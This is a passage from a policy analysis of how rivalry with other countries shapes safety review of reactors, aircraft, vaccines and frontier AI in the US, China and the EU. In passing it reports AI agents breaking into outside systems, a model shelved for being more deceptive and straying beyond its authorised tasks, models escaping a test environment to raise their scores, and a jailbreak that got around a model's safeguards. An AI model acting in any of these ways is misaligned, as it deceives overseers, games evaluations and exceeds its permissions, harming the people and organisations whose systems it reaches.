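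The reform also has motives other than rivalry. Congress had passed a bipartisan law in 2024 directing the NRC to work more efficiently, technology companies want electricity for data centres, and the administration has cut regulation in many fields where China is not part of the debate. The geopolitical argument made the order easier to defend, but Trump might well have signed something similar without it.

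### What has happened since

ExchangeMonitor's *Trump wants wide-ranging NRC overhaul within 18 months* (2025) reported that the NRC immediately promised to comply. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned the next month. The *Financial Times* reported that almost 200 employees left the agency in the first half of 2025.

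Reviews have become faster, but Trump's order doesn't explain all of the change. The NRC approved a small reactor design by the company NuScale six days after he signed it, following a review of less than two years. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after 18 months, instead of the 27 first scheduled. The NRC issued the construction permit in March 2026. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the reactor, which gives the NRC another chance to find problems.

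The shortcut for designs tested elsewhere is more worrying because it is only as safe as the earlier test. NPR reported in January 2026 that the energy department had cut hundreds of pages from its own reactor safety rules without publishing the changes. If the NRC can't revisit risks that the department has covered, it could license a commercial reactor on the basis of a weak review. EASA had the same difficulty when it relied on the FAA's review of MCAS.

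Three former heads of the NRC, Stephen Burns, Allison Macfarlane and Richard Meserve, warned in 2025 that the changes could endanger the nuclear power revival they were meant to help. Macfarlane has also said that a regulator risks an accident if it isn't independent of politics and industry. Former officials may be too fond of the system they ran, but foreign buyers do have reason to trust an American design more if an independent agency has examined it.

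Accident records can't yet settle the argument, because serious reactor accidents are very rare and no commercial reactor licensed under the new deadlines has run long enough to provide useful evidence.

### What went with weak review, and what with strong

| | 737 MAX | Covid vaccines in the US | Reactors under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over five years | Three weeks for Pfizer, after two months' follow-up | At most 18 months |
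| Range of tests | Missed how MCAS could fail | Large trials, then monitoring for rare reactions | Narrower for designs tested elsewhere |
| Strength of evidence | Boeing's untested assumptions about pilots | Standard published before the results | Standards under revision |
| Independence | Boeing responsible for most tasks | FDA staff and outside advisers | More White House influence, smaller expert committee |
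| Power to block | Kept, but the FAA lacked key facts | Kept | Kept, but limited by deadlines and fee caps |

The length of a review was a poor guide to its quality. The FAA missed a fatal flaw in a review that lasted more than five years, while the FDA found the evidence it needed in Pfizer's application within three weeks. The FDA could work quickly because the trial, which took longer, had already happened, and the agency had refused to shorten it.

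Independence and access to information seem to matter more. The FAA and, at first, EASA depended on Boeing to tell them what was dangerous. The FDA analysed detailed trial data itself and published its standard before anyone knew which vaccines would pass. This made it harder for politicians to demand an exception, because everyone could see the standard they wanted to drop. The FDA had no such standard for plasma, and it gave way to political pressure.

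It also helped that vaccine makers wanted a credible review, but a company's self-interest isn't enough. By early 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than it saved by not designing a new aircraft. Boeing had a strong financial reason to prevent them but failed to because its managers underestimated the danger.

Three cases can't show which of these features matters most, and foreign rivalry played a different part in each. For Boeing the rivalry was mostly commercial, and for the FDA it was secondary to an election. Sputnik V and the reactor order are the clearest examples of a government loosening review to get ahead of other countries. The gamble on Sputnik V seems to have turned out well, but nobody will know for years whether the reactor order did.

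## What the United States has done about frontier AI review

President Trump's reactor order and the AI policy he announced in his first week back in office both tied faster review to competition with other countries. Federal policy on frontier AI has been less consistent since then. The administration repealed a reporting rule in January 2025, then moved back towards testing in 2026, after an American model proved very good at finding security flaws in software. The table lists the main federal steps and the dimensions of rigor each affected.

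| Date | Federal step | Effect on review |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report test results | Evidence up |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government testing | Independence up |
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals Biden's order | Evidence down |
| July 2025 | Action plan backs government testing and opposes strict state laws | Range up on paper, but pressure against stricter state review |
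| Spring 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing | Independence up |
| 2 June 2026 | Order offers up to 30 days of voluntary testing for hacking ability | Time and range up, though time by less than in a May draft |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | Power to block up, with little time, evidence or independence |
| September–December 2026 | Six companies promise outside audits | Independence up, if auditors get enough access |

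### From required reports to voluntary tests

Biden's October 2023 executive order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government about its training plans, its protections for the model's weights, and its red-teaming results. Few if any models had reached that threshold at the time. The order did not set a standard that the results had to meet or a minimum time for testing.

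Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Officials lost information they would have received under the order, but it had never given them the power to stop a release. The repeal left the government's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in place. The administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which held those agreements, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the American think tank CSIS. The plan suggested limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for the government to be at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. CSIS found few concrete details about how the administration would do this.

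The plan to test models became more serious in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

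### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

The order that Trump signed on 2 June sets no safety standard and gives nobody the power to enforce one, both of which Hassett's description would have required. According to its text in the Federal Register, nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The time limit attracted the most attention. It was cut from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the final order. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the two versions were otherwise much the same.

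The government may also have more than 30 days before a model's public release to raise a concern. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", who use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If the partners have the model for two weeks before the public does, the government gets up to 44 days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes the 30 days as the period before public release.

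A bigger weakness is that the order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, which the government measures with a classified test. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, although CAISI might still examine such a model under its separate agreements.

The order does not stop a developer from going ahead if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, and it does not require the developer to act on what the testers find. JURIST reported that Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs a bipartisan AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review.

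The June order gave the government more formal access than it had in May, but much less time than the draft would have. Comparing only the laws before and after June would show a small improvement but leave out the stronger rule that was almost adopted instead.

### The June shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to approve AI models, his administration in effect took two models off the market. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

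The order followed about 24 hours of hurried exchanges. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

This was more severe than anything the government had done to a frontier model before, but as a review it was poor in almost every respect except the power to block. Officials had about a day and seem to have acted on one reported weakness instead of a wide range of tests. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company could not easily show that it had fixed the problem. Rasser writes that it is still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim.

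Independence was also doubtful. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so its motives are hard to judge, though its researchers may well have been right. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Some people saw the June order as retaliation. Rasser doesn't rely on that theory, and argues that even a sound technical case needs a proper process.

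In a rigorous review, someone without a stake in the outcome would have reproduced the jailbreak, found out what an attacker could do with it, and compared possible remedies. If the weakness affected only one kind of request, for example, Anthropic might have been able to block those requests while everyone else kept using the model. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that could conduct such reviews, with its own legal powers and protection from industry influence.

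The legal basis was uncertain as well. The government relied on export control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. A power a court might strike down gives a reviewer less protection than one Congress has clearly granted.

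### Auditors by the end of the year

After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, pressure grew for more permanent measures. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards and mandatory, independent audits. Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were already working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

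The White House chose a voluntary accord with AI companies. At the launch on 29 September, Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards.

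The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They must have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

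The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. The auditors' independence will depend on what that contract lets them see and publish. Auditing still goes further than the June order, because an auditor can examine how a company makes decisions as well as what its model can do. But no government body gains the power to delay a release if the auditor objects.

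### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
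| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a release | It can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval first | The Commerce Secretary can block a dangerous model |
| Support | Democratic sponsor, still talking to a Republican | Democratic sponsor | Two Democrats and one Republican |

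The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three in most respects. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, not just before it sold them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

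Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for completing a review under any of the three bills. If Congress adds one, the most important detail will be what happens if the review isn't finished in time. Suppose a regulator has 30 days but needs 40 to complete its tests. If the developer needed approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, it would have to wait another 10 days. If the developer could release its model unless the regulator objected by the deadline, it could launch on day 31 with a quarter of the testing undone.

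The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint that would let developers go ahead if testers missed their deadline. It notes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A government could therefore weaken review without changing the law, by understaffing CAISI. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

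The bills' other weakness is how long they would take. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would start only after 18 months, which would be January 2029 if it became law in July 2027. The act is still a discussion draft, and any bill already introduced will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

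The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that many people criticised for overriding state laws. The version introduced in July 2026 had sponsors from both parties and would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December the bill preserved stronger state laws, but its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was no longer formally attached to it.

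Anthropic has circulated a narrower proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a leaked draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

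The word "imminent" could matter more than the number of deaths, because a test might show that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon without showing that anyone plans to build one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. But a clear threshold would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, when it received a letter with no details.

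### State laws

States have gone further than the federal government in requiring some safety work, though the laws that passed are milder than the early proposals. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

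Independent review was one of the main things legislators bargained over. CSIS reports that RAISE at first required outside evaluations, but that the requirement was removed after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then took it out, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. But Illinois kept a firm requirement in its law, SB 315.

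The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Congress considered a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The states passed their laws anyway, which suggests that federal concern about falling behind China has had limited influence on them.

### Did the speed argument cause these decisions?

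The best evidence that the speed argument changed American review is still Trump's refusal to sign the 90-day draft. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, according to Fortune. He signed the 30-day version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

Even here, China was probably not the only reason, because companies also lose sales when a review delays a finished model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the change mainly as a concession to business. But companies weren't united against the draft, and several had planned to send executives to the May signing. A few well-placed critics, including David Sacks, may have had more influence on the change than the industry as a whole.

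The stricter steps are harder to explain by rivalry. Before April 2026, China was already a serious competitor, but the administration was still dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in attitude to the announcement of Mythos. Officials seem to have taken testing more seriously because they saw a specific danger, while the pressure from China stayed much the same.

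The June shutdown fits the speed argument even less well, since a government concerned above all with staying ahead would hardly have cut off two of its country's best models for 18 days. But the order was aimed at foreigners, and competition also creates the fear that a rival will use a dangerous model. Competition can therefore lead a government to restrict who may use a model while also making it impatient with lengthy testing.

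American politicians also cite global leadership in AI as a reason for more review. Obernolte said in July that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, gives almost the same aim. Politicians use the phrase to support both lighter and heavier rules, so it can't explain much about which rules they choose.

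Companies have also cited competition with China when asking for policy changes. In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI action plan, OpenAI asked it to override state AI laws and warned that the American lead over China was narrow. In the same consultation, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls to protect that lead, and for more government testing of American and foreign models.

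OpenAI got some of what it wanted, because the plan and the later order both opposed strict state laws. But many Republicans already disliked such laws, and companies that operate nationwide have a commercial reason to prefer one set of rules. The lobbying is good evidence that companies thought the China argument would appeal to this administration, but weaker evidence that the argument changed what the administration did.

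### Has the argument persuaded voters?

Most Americans seem to want safety rules despite the race. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. But guardrails are easy to support when the question mentions no drawbacks.

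In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that studies technological competition with China, about 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Transformer, the newsletter that published the comparison of the three bills, also found in its own poll that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

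These results suggest that the speed argument has more influence on officials than on the public. They don't show how many people would change their minds if they were told that China would overtake the United States during a review. To find out, researchers could give that warning to a random half of a sample, ask everyone how long a government should be allowed to test a model, and compare the answers. The result might also depend on the length of the delay, since people could accept a month of testing but oppose a year.

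### What companies do when a rival goes first

Companies still do most frontier review themselves, and some of their safety policies refer directly to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

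The clause makes some sense if the other model has already made a dangerous ability available. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing. But the reasoning fails for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each such model adds a separate danger. And if several developers adopted the clause and each stayed only slightly stricter than the one below, one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry.

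Before Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, although since October 2024 it had also said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it will delay a potentially catastrophic model as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The promise to delay therefore lapses when the race becomes close, which resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team can take precautions only up to the size of its lead.

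The change weakens the power to delay a release, since Anthropic's testers have less reason to count on a pause if they find a serious problem. It may also affect the evidence, because Anthropic has to decide what counts as a significant lead, and it has a reason to judge its lead small if it wants to release a model. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one developer achieves little if a less careful one takes its place. That depends on how many other developers are close behind and whether their models have the same dangerous ability.

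Competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

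OpenAI gave up a launch despite strong competitors at home and abroad, so its reviewers evidently had some power. It also had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because the summer's incidents had damaged its reputation and led politicians to call for regulation. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision is good evidence that a developer will accept a short delay under pressure, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a long one.

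### Chinese rivals or American ones?

A few weeks of review usually matter more in the race between American companies than in the race with China. Suppose a company is six months ahead of the best Chinese developer and three weeks ahead of its closest American competitor. If it holds back a finished model for six weeks and the others keep to their schedules, the American competitor will launch a comparable model first, but the company will still be four and a half months ahead of the Chinese developer.

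The policies don't distinguish between domestic and foreign rivals. OpenAI's clause refers to any other frontier developer, and Anthropic's "significant lead" could be over OpenAI or DeepSeek. But events in early 2026 show how quickly domestic competition can take effect. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut back its use of them. Hours later, Axios reported, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought the agreement left the military a lot of freedom.

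Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies are to blame for this race. He thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Such a law would have helped most with domestic competition, because it could bind every American developer at once. A company that spent six weeks on testing would know that its closest competitors had to do the same.

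Foreign rivalry matters more for a long slowdown than for a testing requirement of a few weeks. Heads of AI companies called for a long slowdown in September 2026, and the same idea was behind that year's "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the idea's best-known supporter, treats the American lead over China as a limit on any slowdown. A few weeks of required testing would use up much less of that lead, and would leave American companies with less reason to fear one another.

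## What China and the European Union have done, and whether rivals copy each other

American developers would have less reason to fear a testing requirement if their Chinese competitors faced one too. China does require testing, though mostly for political content. The European Union also requires testing of the most capable models, and it kept that duty while postponing many others. But a race to the top or the bottom requires governments to respond to one another. Good evidence of a response would be that a government changed its rules after a rival did, its officials cited the rival's rules as their reason, and no domestic explanation fit better.

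### How a Chinese chatbot gets permission to launch

China has required clearance since August 2023, when its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. They cover services for the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost every chatbot. A company goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
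2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Staff put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.
4. It sends the results to the internet regulator's office in its province and gives officials access to the model so that they can run their own tests.
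5. The provincial office passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator, for a final decision.

The figures come from a technical document that TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. An app that uses an already cleared model needs only a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, regulators had cleared 302 services.

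The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the groups covers whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network.

The pass marks would also be too low for those dangers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, especially if the company also filters what users see, but a single set of workable instructions for making a biological weapon could lead to disaster.

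The claim that China doesn't review its models is therefore false. Its process is stricter in two ways than anything the American government requires, because officials test the model themselves and the company can't launch without their approval. The narrower claim that China has no comparable mandatory review for the most severe dangers still holds.

The process also protects Chinese users more than foreign ones. The Interim Measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, and they contain no specific rule on publishing a model's weights for anyone in the world to download.

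### Chinese rules soften too

Chinese officials have weakened AI rules to avoid falling behind. Their first draft of rules for generative AI, in April 2023, would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because they relied on models trained on the wider internet. The final version was milder.

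Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that China moves through a longer cycle, shifting the balance between control and growth as it reassesses its technological and economic position, and that it is more willing to regulate when it considers that position strong. The 2023 draft fits this pattern, since officials softened it while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. This is some of the best evidence that foreign rivalry can loosen review. But the officials were responding to an American product, and the United States had no comparable rule for them to undercut.

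More recent changes have loosened some rules and tightened others. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies finalized a regulation on AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found it less strict overall than the December draft but stricter on protecting children.

### Severe dangers move up the agenda

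Chinese institutions have paid much more attention to severe dangers over the past year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked the risk of losing control of AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark.

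On 14 September the committee published TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which covers cyberattacks by autonomous agents, models that deceive their evaluators, and AI that improves itself faster than people can control. One passage describes models that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The behavior it describes closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did over the summer, so Chinese officials may be learning from American accidents.

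The framework isn't binding and calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", but it could still influence review. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick regulators can use when they supervise companies, in an interview republished by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

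Thorbecke reports that officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. That law would be better evidence of China's intentions than the framework, because it could require testing for severe dangers before release.

### What Moonshot removed from its model

Chinese companies have recently gone beyond what the filing rules require. In the best-documented case, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

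Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so a skilled attacker could train the missing material back in. Leaving the material out is nonetheless a sensible precaution for an open model, because users can remove a trained refusal more easily than they can add expertise the model never learned.

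Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its position by taking the precaution. In early December its model ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka. Moonshot is one example of a developer giving up some ability under strong competition, although hacking skill may matter little to most of its customers.

Other Chinese developers took safety steps within weeks. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited cybersecurity training data in its Hy4 model to reduce misuse. Tencent also published an 81-page system card with outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

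DeepSeek hired the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms support the report's independence. But the report appeared on 26 November, and the "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from mid-August. If so, the published assessment came too late to affect the release.

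These companies started with a weak record on safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

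The recent steps by Chinese firms came so close together that they could reflect a race to the top, or they could equally have a common cause. The firms had reasons to look responsible both at home and abroad. The CAC had warned about loss of control and biological risks by early September, and American officials were threatening Chinese developers. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China.

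### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

China's government rejected the American calls for slower development in September but didn't deny the danger. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. TC260 published its warnings about loss of control during that dispute.

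The ministry had an obvious reason to object. In the essay that started the debate, Dario Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. Even a Chinese official who wanted slower development would have found it hard to endorse a plan to keep China behind.

The response is good evidence that China won't readily join a slowdown on American terms. Guo wasn't asked about a few weeks of testing for severe dangers, so the response is little evidence of whether China would accept that. China already makes companies wait for permission to launch, so it can hardly object to pre-release review in principle.

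### What Europe requires of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the EU threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

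A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They normally bring in outside evaluators and report to the Commission on the model by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

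Europe's review is almost the reverse of China's. It covers the most severe dangers, but the developer carries out most of it and doesn't need permission to launch. After launch, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall the model.

### What Europe postponed, and why

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of its digital omnibus package. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version that treated some of the Act's duties very differently from others.

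| Duty | What changed |
|---|---|
| Testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Left alone |
| Checks on AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Checks on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | Short delay for systems already on sale |
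| Sexual images of real people without their consent | New ban on AI systems that make them |

Competitiveness was one of the Commission's main stated reasons for the proposal. It said the package would cut companies' costs and encourage innovation, and estimated that it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The proposal followed a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that heavy regulation was one reason Europe had fallen behind the United States in technology. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause on the AI Act's next rules for high-risk uses.

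The Commission also had a reason for the delay unrelated to foreign rivals. The technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules were late, and even a government without foreign competitors might hesitate to enforce duties that nobody had finished defining. Competition therefore explains only part of the delay.

The Commission treated frontier models differently, even under direct pressure. The American government criticised the code of practice while officials were drafting it, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time the next month.

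One explanation is that the Commission takes the severe dangers more seriously. Another is that the high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies, while the frontier duties apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. Relaxing the frontier duties would have helped European business less. If the second explanation is right, Europe was responding more to competition for business than to a race for capability, and its frontier rules might be less secure if it had more frontier developers of its own.

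Enforcement could also weaken while the written duties stay in place, as happened with labour practices and pollution in some studies of regulatory competition. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether this is happening.

### What the leaders agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their agreements on AI have been small, and none requires either country to test a model before release.

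Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026).

In September Xi went to Washington, where the two governments agreed on the regular dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

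The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's official summary had one line on AI safety, which called for cooperation and for AI to remain under human control. Thorbecke reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

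Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The talks could improve review indirectly if testers started to compare methods, but that may be hard to arrange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models often lack the power to regulate them. If the talks are between officials who have authority but little testing expertise, they might produce little beyond more statements about human control.

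### Who responds to whom?

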